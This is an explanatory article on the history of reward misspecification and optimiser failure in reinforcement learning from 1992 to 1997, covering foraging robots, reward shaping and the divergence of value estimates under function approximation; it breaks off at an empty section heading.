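# Reward misspecification and optimiser failure in reinforcement learning before the terms outer and inner alignment

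## Reward functions, learning algorithms and the two ways they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. An engineer writes a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each step, rather than listing the correct actions. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's behaviour to maximise the total reward. This can fail in two ways. In reward misspecification, the rule gives high rewards to the wrong behaviour. In optimiser failure, the algorithm does not find behaviour that scores well, even though the rule may be sound. Engineers encountered both problems from the early 1990s on and described them as bugs, instabilities and local optima. In 2019, AI safety researchers drew a related distinction between outer and inner alignment.

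### The learning loop

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, three steps from a door that its designer wants it to go through. At each step, the program controlling the robot receives the state, a description of the situation, which here is just the robot's position. The program picks an action (forward, back or stay), the robot carries it out, and the reward function returns a number, say 1 when the robot passes through the door and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the learning algorithm changes this rule.

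The algorithm's target is the return, the sum of rewards over time. Engineers usually discount it: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks through the door on its third step earns 0.81. One that first stands still for two steps earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and one that never arrives earns nothing. The discount favours speed, although the designer never wrote a reward for it. Kober, Bagnell and Peters warn in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* that the choice of γ often changes which behaviour is optimal, and that too low a value can make even a robot's optimal controller unstable. A poor choice of γ can therefore specify the wrong task even when the designer has written the reward function carefully.

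### Splitting the shortfall

Write U for the designer's objective, taken as a score for whole policies: how well does this way of behaving serve what the designer wants? Usually nobody has written U down. Write R for the reward function, which somebody did write. Let π_U be the best policy for U, π_R the policy with the highest return under R, and π_L the policy that the algorithm actually delivers. The designer's disappointment is the gap between π_U and π_L, both scored by U, and it splits in two:

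$$U(\pi_U) - U(\pi_L) = \big[U(\pi_U) - U(\pi_R)\big] + \big[U(\pi_R) - U(\pi_L)\big]$$

The first bracket, the reward term, is what the designer would lose even with a perfect optimiser. The second, the optimiser term, is the further loss from ending up with π_L instead of π_R. The identity simply subtracts U(π_R) and adds it back. It is used here to compare cases and is not a historical formula.

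For the door robot, let U be the percentage of attempts in which it gets through the door within twenty steps. Walking straight ahead scores 100. If the reward R is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, walking straight ahead is also the best policy for R, so the reward term is zero. If the algorithm returns a policy that succeeds in only 40% of attempts, the entire shortfall of 60 points is due to the optimiser.

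Suppose the designer, hoping to speed up learning, adds 0.2 for every step that ends on the mat, the last cell before the door. Walking straight through returns 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.99. Walking to the mat and staying there forever returns 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 1.80, so this is the best policy for R. Its U is 0 and the reward term is 100.

A clumsy learner does better than that. Suppose the learned policy goes to the mat and stays there, except that on one step in ten it moves forward by mistake. It takes two steps to reach the mat, which leaves eighteen chances for a mistake, so it gets through the door in time with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The shortfall is only 15, the sum of a reward term of 100 and an optimiser term of −85. The designer sees a robot that mostly works and may well blame the remaining failures on too little training. But more training removes the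 mistakes that got the robot through the door.

| Mistaken steps forward on the mat | Return under R | U | Reward term | Optimiser term | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 10 | 1.37 | 85 | 100 | −85 | 15 |
| 1 step in 100 | 1.73 | 17 | 100 | −17 | 83 |
| none | 1.80 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The optimiser term can be negative because the identity scores everything by U. No learned policy can score higher than π_R on R, but one can score higher than π_R on U, so a weak optimiser can hide a bad reward.

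This has also been measured outside toy corridors. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) took four simulated tasks (traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine flawed reward functions for them, each paired with a second reward that stood in for the designer's objective. They trained policies on the flawed rewards, varied the size of the neural networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand, and scored the results on the stand-in rewards. These scores dropped in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. In one traffic task, the objective was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the main road then kept their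 speed, which raised the average speed, but the average commute also rose because the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

In the other four cases, greater capability did no such damage. One Riverraid reward, for example, favoured staying alive while shooting little, and larger networks typically flew better and also scored more points in the game. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) claims more broadly that, across a wide range of environments and pairs of rewards, optimising the written reward is likely to help the true objective at first and harm it past some point. Together, the two papers support the claim that such harm is often the eventual result, so good early behaviour is weak evidence that a reward is good.

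For a real robot, π_R usually can't be computed, so the designer sees the total shortfall but not the size of each term. The split is also ambiguous when several policies are optimal under the reward. For example, a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the good ones, so the size of each term depends on which policy is chosen as π_R.

### How an optimiser fails

The simplest failure is that the learner never encounters the reward. A learning algorithm relies on differences in return, so if every attempt gets the same return, as Kober and colleagues point out, it has no basis for identifying a better policy. Their example is a table tennis robot that is rewarded only for winning a match and may wear out before it wins one. Similarly, suppose a robot must pass ten junctions with four exits each to reach the door, and one wrong turn ends the attempt. If it chooses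 at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At one attempt a minute, a million attempts take about two years of running day and night.

Engineers call such a reward sparse. It may express the designer's objective perfectly, in which case the reward term is zero and the failure comes entirely from the optimiser. Designers usually respond by changing the reward to include partial progress, which is called reward shaping. The 0.2 on the mat was a shaping reward. Shaping can introduce a misspecified reward while fixing an optimiser failure.

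Divergence is a different kind of failure. Many algorithms estimate a value for each state, which is the return the robot can expect from there on, and choose actions that lead to high-value states instead of adjusting the policy directly. The algorithm updates each estimate by moving it towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so estimates are based partly on other estimates. If a table holds one entry per state, each update changes only one entry. But the table soon becomes too large as the state gains dimensions. Kober and colleagues describe a robot arm that bounces a ball on a racket, whose state has twenty dimensions. With ten levels for each dimension, the table would need 10²⁰ entries.

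Engineers therefore use function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has a limited number of parameters, such as a neural network. Correcting the estimate for one state now changes the estimates for others, possibly including the one used as the target. Errors can then compound and make the estimates grow without limit. Kober and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which a small change in the policy causes a large change in the values, which then causes a large change in the policy. On a physical robot, a large, sudden change of policy is dangerous in itself.

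Policy search, the other large family of methods, avoids some of this by adjusting the policy's parameters directly, in small steps that raise the return. It can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a much better policy exists. For example, a robot might be rewarded for being close to a door that is behind a glass wall, with a gap some way along the wall. When the robot is pressed against the glass, any small detour reduces its reward, so the search leaves it there.

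Real examples cannot always be classified clearly as failures of the reward or of the optimiser. In the ball-bouncing task, Kober and colleagues consider a reward that includes the distance between the ball and the highest point it should reach. They write that many locally optimal solutions would simply lift the racket with the ball resting on it, and they offer this as a case of a learner exploiting its reward in a way the designer did not foresee. But because these solutions are only locally optimal, the search may also be at fault. The description does not establish whether proper bouncing would have earned a higher return. If it would have, a stronger optimiser might have found it under the same reward; if not, the reward needs rewriting.

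### Causes on neither side

Robots are expensive and wear out, and a physical task cannot run faster than real time, so engineers often train policies in a simulator. Even if the reward is right and the optimiser succeeds there, the robot can still fail in the laboratory, because small modelling errors accumulate until the simulated and real robots behave differently. According to Kober and colleagues, policies often transfer well for systems that settle down by themselves, but often transfer badly for tasks such as balancing a pole, where every small deviation grows. Modelling errors can also make a task seem harder than it is. In their simulation, ball-bouncing looked harder to control than it was on the real robot.

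A search can also find policies that exploit errors in the simulator. Pan and colleagues trained Riverraid policies to survive for a long time while shooting little, and some of these policies exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

The remaining cause is a policy class too small to contain a good policy. The class is the set of policies that the program can express, given its inputs, available actions and parameters. If the door robot's sensor measures the distance to the door but not the direction, training cannot make it walk straight there from both sides. Engineers shrink the class to make learning tractable, by dividing continuous positions into coarse regions or by leaving fine control to fixed routines. Kober and colleagues report from their own experience that giving such routines part of the control severely limits how dynamically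 a robot can move.

How the identity counts these two causes depends on what "best" means. A simulator error inflates the reward term if π_R is the best policy in simulation, but it enters the optimiser term if π_R is the best policy in reality. A small policy class looks like optimiser failure if π_R is the best of all conceivable policies, and counts in neither term if π_R is only the best in that class. When reading a case, it is safer to note these causes separately than to assign them to either term.

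### Hand-written rewards and what their designers could see

From 1992 to 2018, designers mostly wrote reward functions by hand, partly because stating what counts as success is often far simpler than describing how to achieve it. A formula also lets the designer weigh one concern against another. For example, a hard shot in table tennis may win the point but damage the arm, so the reward can include a penalty for force. Methods for inferring a reward from expert demonstrations reached machine learning only in the late 1990s, and they need an expert to demonstrate. Developers of today's large models have other sources of reward, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, labels from AI systems and programs that check answers.

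Writing a reward function by hand meant revising it repeatedly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example from a later and narrower field. Eight teams that had published on reinforcement learning for driving described how they designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. That procedure tunes the reward to the algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth et al. (2023) confirmed in experiments that a reward function can be overfit to one learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training. A reward that gives good behaviour with one algorithm may then give bad behaviour with another, and it is not obvious whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault.

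The designer could diagnose a failure by plotting the return over the course of training and watching the robot. A return stuck at its starting level suggests that the learner never found the reward, and value estimates that swing wildly or explode suggest divergence. A high return combined with absurd behaviour suggests a fault in the reward function. A return that levels off somewhere in the middle, with mediocre behaviour to match, is harder to diagnose. The cause could be a local optimum, a policy class that is too small, or a reward whose best policy is mediocre. The designer cannot use the plot to distinguish these causes without knowing how high the return could have gone.

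## Foraging robots that rarely earned a reward (1992–1994)

As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Maja Matarić taught a group of small robots to forage, which meant finding pucks and carrying them home. From earlier experiments she had worked out by hand what a robot should do in each situation, so she could judge a learning robot by how much of this policy it recovered. She published the work in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) and described the trials at length in her thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994).

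### Sixteen conditions and four behaviours

Each of the four robots had a wheeled base, a gripper, bump and infra-red sensors, and a radio, which it used to detect nearby robots. It computed its position from the ultrasound pulses of two fixed beacons. Matarić programmed some reflexes herself. A robot closed its gripper on any puck between its fingers, dropped the puck on reaching home, and steered away from obstacles. She programmed obstacle avoidance because learning it by trial and error could have damaged the robot. The robots only had to learn when to use four ready-made behaviours: wandering, homing, resting, and dispersion (moving away from other robots).

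Four yes-or-no facts defined the robot's condition: whether it was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether it was night by its internal clock. These gave sixteen possible conditions and, with four behaviours, 64 condition-behaviour pairs. The robot kept a value for each pair, and all the values started equal. Whenever its condition changed, it credited any reward to the current pair, stopped what it was doing and chose again. It picked a behaviour it had not yet tried in the new condition or, if it had tried them all, the one with the highest value.

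Matarić compared three reward schemes. In the first, a robot earned a reward only for dropping a puck at home. The second added rewards for grasping a puck and for being at home when the clock switched from night to day. It also penalised the robot for dropping a puck anywhere else or being away from home at the switch. The third kept all of these and added two progress estimators, functions that reward or punish a robot while a behaviour is still under way. She ran twenty fifteen-minute trials of each scheme and discarded runs with persistent sensor failures.

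| Reward scheme | Learning rule | Share of the hand-derived policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | Q-learning | at most one third |
| Several events | running sum of rewards | at least half, around 60% on average |
| Several events and two progress estimators | running sum of rewards | at least two thirds |

The first two rows differ in learning rule as well as reward. Q-learning values a behaviour at the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best choice in the condition that follows, while the running sum adds up what each pair of condition and behaviour has earned. The second and third rows use the same learning rule, so comparing them shows the effect of the reward more clearly. The score measures agreement with Matarić's own policy, not the number of pucks brought home. She had tested that policy against alternatives, so agreement with it is a reasonable stand-in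 for performance, but a robot with a different and equally good policy would score lower.

### Why one reward at the end taught so little

Rewards for delivery are sparse, so when a robot has just picked up a puck far from home, no reward distinguishes homing from wandering until the first delivery. Nothing rules out wandering before then, since any behaviour might eventually earn a reward.

When a reward does arrive, the robot credits it to whatever it was doing at that moment, which is sometimes the wrong thing. A robot that is wandering or avoiding an obstacle may enter the home region by chance with a puck and receive the full reward. Matarić calls such rewards fortuitous. The robot then needs many more trials to learn that wandering does not usually lead home.

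Q-learning passes credit for a delivery back to earlier choices one step at a time. The delivery first raises the value of the last step, and the step before it gains value only when the robot goes through the same sequence again. This works if one condition regularly follows another. It doesn't work with several robots in a small arena, because another robot may get in the way at any point and change what comes next. Matarić concluded that the order of a robot's behaviours had too little structure for discounting to be useful.

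Matarić's robots also had only a quarter of an hour to learn. The proofs that Q-learning converges assume infinitely many trials, and she put the practical requirement at hundreds of thousands for states described by up to ten bits. Her conditions needed only four bits, but the time was still very short. Under the delivery reward, the robots learned the same few pairs in every trial, those that earned a reward immediately and reliably.

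She attributed the poor score to insufficient feedback, which makes it an optimiser failure. Her table of correct behaviours suggests that the reward was partly at fault too. In four of the sixteen conditions, all at home at night, the correct behaviour is to rest. A resting robot delivers no pucks, so a reward for deliveries alone would have given even a perfect optimiser no reason to rest. The second scheme rewarded the robot for waking up at home, so it corrected an omission in the reward as well as making rewards more frequent. The scores do not show how much of the improvement came from each change.

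### How a progress estimator works

The homing estimator switches on when a robot grasps a puck. From then on it compares the robot's distance from home with the distance a moment earlier:

$$R_H = \begin{cases} +a & \text{if the robot is nearer home} \\ -b & \text{if it is farther away} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both a and b are positive. Suppose each equals 1 and the robot takes a reading every second. Ten seconds of homing add 10 to the value of homing in that condition, whereas ten seconds of aimless wandering add roughly zero, so the robot can distinguish the two long before it delivers anything. Wandering still earns the delivery reward if the robot happens to reach home, but homing now earns reward steadily along the way. The second estimator works similarly when another robot is close, rewarding the robot for increasing the distance and penalising it for failing to.

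An estimator also serves as a timer. If a behaviour makes no progress for a fixed period, the robot abandons it and tries another. The third scheme therefore changed how the robots explored as well as what they earned. The timer alone might have produced some of the scheme's advantage in the scores, by helping the optimiser without changing the reward function.

What the robots learned supports the view that the estimators were responsible for the improvement. Radio delays often gave a robot the wrong position, which made its estimate of progress wrong too. Even so, the pairs that involved carrying a puck settled quickly. The pairs involved in finding pucks, for which Matarić had no estimator, took longer, and their values fluctuated at first. Some pairs remained unlearned because their conditions rarely arose, such as nightfall while a robot was carrying a puck and avoiding another robot.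 Adding robots slowed learning under all three schemes, most of all under the delivery reward.

### A box-pushing robot with three rewards

Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell of IBM had already met the same problem with OBELIX, a robot that pushed empty cartons across a cluttered laboratory. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), they wrote that learning was slow because "rewards are infrequent". To address this, they split the task into modules and wrote a separate reward for each, an approach they also described in the journal article *Automatic Programming of Behavior-Based Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (1992).

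A conference paper by Mahadevan and Connell (1991) describes how OBELIX chose among five movements using 18 bits of sensor data, which allow about a quarter of a million states. When the robot moved forward, the finding module earned 3 points if the front sonars detected something near and lost 1 if they did not. The pushing module earned 1 point for each step on which the robot kept moving forward in contact with a box and lost 3 when it lost contact. A third module took over when the robot got stuck, earning 1 point for getting it moving again and losing 3 while it stayed stuck. The designers set by hand when each module applied and which took priority.

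Their first attempt, which they call "our initial unsuccessful approach", was a single learner that earned 1 for pushing a box and 0 otherwise. In runs of 2,000 steps, it pushed a box on 35 steps with one version of the learning algorithm and on 27 with another. The modular robot did so on 72 and 65 steps, respectively.

The box-pushing result is stronger evidence of optimiser failure than the foraging robots' scores. The experimenters counted box-pushing steps, and the single learner was rewarded for almost exactly that, so the reward can explain hardly any of its shortfall. The modular robot, whose modules also learned from other rewards, did about twice as well on the same measure. The extra rewards may not explain all of the improvement, because each module also had a smaller problem to solve and the designers had supplied the rules for switching between modules. Even the better robot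 pushed boxes in under 4% of its steps, partly because sonar is poor at detecting them.

### Shaping, from animals to robots

In *Robot Shaping*, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994) gave this kind of help a lasting name, "shaping". They used reinforcement learning to guide simulated and real robots towards a behaviour chosen in advance. Their learning program, Alecsys, was a classifier system. Such a system strengthens or weakens condition-action rules according to reward and uses a genetic algorithm to breed new rules from the stronger ones. They got the best results when the program's structure and the training strategy both matched the structure of the target behaviour. For example, a robot might first learn basic responses and then learn to coordinate them.

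The word "shaping" came from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, along with the vocabulary of reinforcement, as Shalizi notes in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of Dorigo and Colombetti's later book. An animal trainer who wants a pigeon to turn a full circle first rewards a slight turn, then rewards only larger turns once the pigeon makes them. Matarić's progress rewards, by contrast, stayed in force throughout a trial, so a robot could keep being rewarded for partial progress however long it had been learning.

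*The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2004) describes shaping as "a widely used methodology" and cites both Matarić and the Italian pair.

### What an added reward could get wrong

All these designers responded to an optimiser failure by writing more rewards. For the delivery reward, a designer had to decide only what counts as a delivery. Matarić's third scheme had five events and two estimators, with nine constants to set. She tried different weights and found that they made learning neither faster nor more stable, so the exact numbers mattered little for her robots. But the scheme still had more places where a reward could fail to match the task.

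The homing estimator could reward a robot for moving back and forth without delivering a puck. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each metre towards home and loses 0.5 for each metre away from it. A robot that carries a puck one metre back and forth gains 0.5 on every round trip, and can keep doing so while it stays outside the home region. If a delivery earns 10, twenty round trips earn as much. If the reward and penalty per metre were equal, the loop would earn nothing. The thesis specifies only that one constant is positive and the other negative, which does not rule out the loop.

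Matarić's robots were poorly equipped to find such a loop. They could choose only among four ready-made behaviours, none of which was shuttling, and they learned from a running sum of immediate rewards, which gave them no way to plan a small loss now for a larger gain later. The narrow choice of policies limited what the robots could learn, but it also protected the reward from exploitation. In 1998, a simulated bicycle with finer control of its movements did find such a loop, and a theorem on safe shaping rewards followed a year later.

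A milder effect may be visible in the thesis's table of values for one robot trained with the estimators. The robot's preferred behaviour matches the hand-derived policy in fifteen of the sixteen conditions. The exception is when it is carrying a puck by day, away from home, with another robot close by. The policy is to go home, but the table gives wandering a value of 100 and homing 95. In that condition, one of the estimators rewards any movement away from the other robot, whatever the direction. A difference of five points in a single table could easily be noise, but Matarić observed that this estimator made several behaviours look equally good when another robot was near.

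She calls designing rewards "perhaps the most difficult aspect of setting up a reinforcement learning algorithm" and says a reward function "biases what the agent can learn". She warns that estimates of progress can be inconsistent and sometimes wrong. She has in mind noise, lucky rewards and conflicts between goals, though she expected no conflict in foraging because all the rewards served the same end. Her discussion of the estimators does not consider a robot that collects progress rewards instead of delivering pucks.

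Mahadevan and Connell present the separate rewards mainly as an advantage, because simple rewards are easy to write and the robot earns them more often. They acknowledge that the finding reward, meant to lead OBELIX to boxes, "encourages the box finder to go toward objects". Those objects include walls, and the module for getting unstuck dealt with some of the consequences.

### How the reward changed a team

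Tucker Balch tested Matarić's approach over more trials and studied how the reward affected a group of robots. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (Balch, 1999), teams of one to eight simulated robots collected red and blue objects and took each to the bin of the same colour. The robots used Q-learning to choose among six behaviours. A local reward went only to the robot that delivered an object, while a global reward went to every robot when any of them made a delivery. A third scheme followed Matarić in adding rewards for picking up an object and for moving towards the bin.

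Teams with the global reward performed worst, although that reward came closest to what the designer wanted from a team. In a team of eight equally successful robots, seven of every eight rewards a robot receives are for another robot's delivery, and these reinforce whatever the receiving robot was doing at the time. Teams with the local and shaped rewards performed nearly identically, and as well as the best hand-written program.

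To measure how much the robots in a team differed, Balch grouped those with similar policies and calculated

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of the team in group i. Eight robots with one policy score 0, two groups of four score 1, and eight robots that all differ score 3. Teams with the global reward were the most diverse and those with the shaped reward usually the least. A group might consist of all the robots that collect red objects, for instance, so the choice of reward influenced whether robots specialised, although H measures differences between policies and does not record who carried what. In foraging, the more diverse teams did worse. In Balch's separate experiments with robot soccer, they did better, so a reward that makes robots alike may suit one task and harm another.

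In simulation, the robots learned fastest with the shaped reward, but with enough trials the plain local reward worked as well. More training therefore fixed the optimiser failure without any extra rewards. Matarić's physical robots had only fifteen minutes each, which was too short for this. Balch also adjusted the rewards to suit his algorithm. When nothing had happened, Matarić gave a reward of zero, whereas Balch gave a negative reward because Q-learning then converged sooner.

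Of these designers, Balch came closest to stating the risk in general terms. He wrote that the measure of performance and the reward function are "often quite different and must be treated separately". He preferred to reward only deliveries, for "greater generality and less programmer bias", but thought shaped rewards might be better when a robot had to learn quickly.

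## Value estimates that grew without limit (1993–1997)

Matarić's robots learned little because they received rewards too rarely. In the mid-1990s, other researchers saw learning fail even on small simulated problems where rewards or costs were plentiful and the best policy was known. Sometimes the value estimates grew with every update. These failures began when researchers replaced the table of values with a formula.

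### Why a table is safe

The name for updating one value estimate from another is bootstrapping. Temporal-difference learning, its simplest form, applies this rule after each step from a state s to a state s′:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

V is the estimated value, and α is a small number that scales the correction. The term in brackets is the gap between the target, R + γV(s′), and the current estimate.

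With a table, this works even if the first estimates are guesses. Suppose γ is 0.9 and no entry is wrong by more than 10. The target is a real reward plus 0.9 times an estimate, so on average it is wrong by at most 9. Once the algorithm has updated every entry often enough, the largest error approaches 9, then 8.1, and eventually zero.

With function approximation this argument fails, because a correction to V(s) may also move V(s′), and the target with it.

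### Two states and one parameter

An example associated with John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reduces the problem to a single parameter, w. There are two states, and the first always leads to the second. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The formula estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, so both estimates are exactly right when w = 0.

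Now suppose the algorithm updates only the first state. The gap between target and estimate is 0 + γ·2w − w, or (2γ − 1)w. The algorithm adds α times this gap to w:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)w = [1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)]\,w$$

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. The first update raises the estimate from 1 to 1.08, but it also raises the target from 1.8 to 1.944. A smaller α slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the factor exceeds 1 whenever γ is above one half.

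Updating the second state as well can prevent this. Suppose the episode ends there, so that the second state's target is zero and its gap is −2w. Changing w by one unit changes the second state's estimate by two, so the update adds α × 2 × (−2w), or −0.4w, which multiplies w by 0.6. A learner that updates both states multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, on each pass. After ten passes, w is down to about 1% of its starting value. This example uses the same reward and formula as before and changes only which states are updated.

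Leemon Baird published a larger counterexample of this kind in *Residual Algorithms* (1995), in which several states share a parameter with the state they all lead to. He also proposed the residual gradient method to fix the problem. The ordinary rule treats the target as constant, although changing w changes the target too. Baird's method accounts for how w affects both the estimate and the target, and reduces the squared gap itself. In the two-state example, each update multiplies w by 1 − α(2γ − 1)², or 0.936, so w shrinks towards zero even if the algorithm never updates the second state.

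Residual gradient methods did not replace the ordinary update rule. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear formulas, but the recent successes with deep neural networks came from algorithms without this guarantee.

### Half the combinations diverged

The two-state example involves no choice of action, so its runaway estimates do no damage. Such estimates matter once a program compares them to choose actions. Justin Boyan and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University showed what can happen then in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1995). They framed their problems as minimising costs rather than maximising rewards, which is mathematically equivalent.

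In their simplest task, a program had to reach the upper right-hand corner of a square in steps of length 0.05, with a penalty of 0.5 per step. The true total penalty from a point (x, y) to the goal is 20 − 10x − 10y, which forms a tilted plane. A second version added two oval puddles with heavy penalties for crossing them. In a third task, a car with a weak engine had to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another.

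Boyan and Moore's algorithm, smooth value iteration, began with a fixed sample of states and a complete model of the task. For each state, it found the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated cost from the next state. It then fitted a function to these sums and repeated the process with the new estimates. Boyan and Moore tried linear and quadratic regression, a neural network, and locally weighted regression, which fits a separate simple model around each point.

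| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Local weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square without puddles | lucky | diverged | good | lucky |
| Square with puddles | – | – | diverged | diverged |
| Car on the hill | – | – | good | diverged |

"Good" means the function fitted the estimates accurately at every stage and reached the right answer. "Lucky" means it fitted some stages badly but still ended with an optimal policy. Four of the eight combinations diverged. Boyan and Moore also describe a possible outcome they call "bad convergence", in which the estimates settle but the policy is poor.

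The quadratic fails even though it can represent the correct cost surface, a plane, exactly. After m rounds of value iteration, the estimates cover only the next m steps, so in the early rounds the cost surface is flat over most of the square and bends down to zero near the goal. A quadratic fitted to this shape puts the cost too low in the corner farthest from the goal. When the next round compares neighbouring points, stepping towards that corner appears to reduce the cost. The estimates there fall further, the error grows with each round, and the resulting policy leads away from the goal.

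Local weighted regression could fit the true cost surface of the puddle task almost perfectly, but value iteration still consistently diverged when using it. Testing whether a formula can represent the right answer therefore doesn't show whether an algorithm will find it.

Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, avoided fitting the intermediate surfaces. It started from the goal, whose cost is known to be zero, and gradually added states to the training set. Before adding a state, it simulated a run from there under the current policy and checked that the run reached the goal at roughly the estimated cost. The training values therefore came from actual paths. Grow-Support reached near-optimal policies in all eight combinations and often needed less computation. The published version assumed that actions have predictable results. Boyan and Moore expected it to need more computation without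 that assumption, because each check would take several simulated runs.

### Sutton's reply

Richard Sutton, then at the University of Massachusetts, replied a year later in a paper with the same main title, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996). He reported good results on all three tasks and on a harder one, in which a two-link robot has to swing its feet above a bar like a gymnast.

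Sutton laid several overlapping grids over the space of states, each slightly offset from the others. Each cell had a weight, and the estimate for a state was the sum of the weights of the cells containing it. For the puddle task he used five grids of five by five cells. Correcting the estimate for one state therefore changed only the estimates for nearby states that shared a cell with it. The learning rule was sarsa, which resembles Q-learning but updates each estimate using the estimated value of the action the learner actually takes next, instead of the highest estimated value among the available actions. The program had no model of the task and updated the estimates for the states it passed through.

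Sutton said the most important differences from Boyan and Moore's work were his local grids and learning from live experience. He changed both at once, along with the learning rule, so his successes do not show how much each change contributed. The grids alone probably do not explain them, because local weighted regression is also local and had diverged on the puddle task.

Sutton then tested the idea behind Boyan and Moore's remedy, learning from real outcomes instead of other estimates. In temporal-difference methods, the parameter λ controls this choice. At λ = 0 the target uses only the next reward and the next estimate, at λ = 1 it uses only the rewards that follow, and values in between mix the two. Across four tasks, two of them from other studies, performance was best at intermediate values and worst at λ = 1. He concluded that there was little reason to give up bootstrapping. However,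 his learner at λ = 1 averaged over the outcomes of exploratory, partly random behaviour, while Grow-Support checked individual paths in a predictable simulator. His results are therefore evidence against learning from raw outcomes in general, but they do not test Grow-Support directly.

### What Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved

By then there were experiments and counterexamples on both sides. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the method's parameters converge with probability 1 under certain conditions. The theorem covers formulas that are linear in their parameters, meaning weighted sums of fixed features of the state, and requires those features to be independent of each other. The learner must also update the states in the order it visits them, along one endless run, while α decreases at a suitable rate.

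The theorem also limits how wrong the final estimates can be. A shorter conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives the bound as

$$\text{final error} \le \frac{1 - \lambda\gamma}{1 - \gamma} \times \text{smallest possible error}$$

where the smallest possible error is that of the best fit the formula allows, and both errors give more weight to states that the learner visits often. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 at λ = 0, 1.9 at λ = 0.9 and 1 at λ = 1. If the formula can represent the true values exactly, the algorithm finds them for any λ. The bound favours high values of λ, whereas Sutton's experiments favoured intermediate ones. The two are compatible, because the bound concerns the estimates after endless training and Sutton measured performance over the first few dozen trials.

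Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse about sampling. If states are sampled with long-run frequencies that differ from those of the process itself, then the simplest version of the algorithm diverges for some process with the original frequencies and some linear formula. The two-state example fails for this reason, since a real run through the first state would also visit the second. They credited Sutton with pointing out the importance of sampling from live experience.

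The theorem covers only part of what Sutton did. His grids form a linear formula and he updated states as he visited them, as the theorem assumes, but his program also changed its policy as it learned. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed a process with fixed probabilities, which corresponds to evaluating a fixed policy. They also constructed a nonlinear formula for which the algorithm diverges, but they called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could fail in the same way.

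### Overestimates from taking the maximum

Another weakness of Q-learning is that its target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz showed in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that this makes estimates too high even when the errors in the individual estimates average to zero.

Suppose a robot has five actions, each worth exactly 1, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −0.1 and +0.1. An average of the five estimates would be right, but the algorithm takes the largest, which is usually one that is too high. For n equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the expected excess is

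$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

which here is 0.067. The algorithm multiplies this by γ and passes it back to the previous state, where the maximum adds another excess.

The excess can reverse the order of the estimates along the way to a distant goal. If only the goal pays a reward, a state's true value is multiplied by γ for each extra step away from it. With γ = 0.98, the value one step farther back should drop from 1 to 0.98. The excess raises that estimate to 0.98 × 1.067, or about 1.05, so the farther state appears better. Thrun and Schwartz showed that if the maximum excess, c, recurs at every step, learning is expected to fail whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), or about 0.94 in this example. For another unfavourable case, a sixty-step route with five actions and a goal worth 1, they calculated that the errors must stay below about 0.0094.

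Thrun and Schwartz tested the idea with a simulated robot that received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision, trying six kinds of function approximator. Even the best one failed completely at γ = 0.98, and two never did better than random movement. With another, the estimates often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1. The bounds assume independent errors of a particular kind, so they are not precise predictions for real networks, but they explain why movement tasks are vulnerable. Many small movements are almost equally useful, and taking the maximum over similar values causes the most overestimation. Thrun and Schwartz expected less overestimation in board games, where few moves are good.

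Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* later changed the maximisation step itself. It kept two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to value it, so that a chance overestimate in the first no longer inflated the result. The method sometimes underestimates values instead.

### Policies that oscillate

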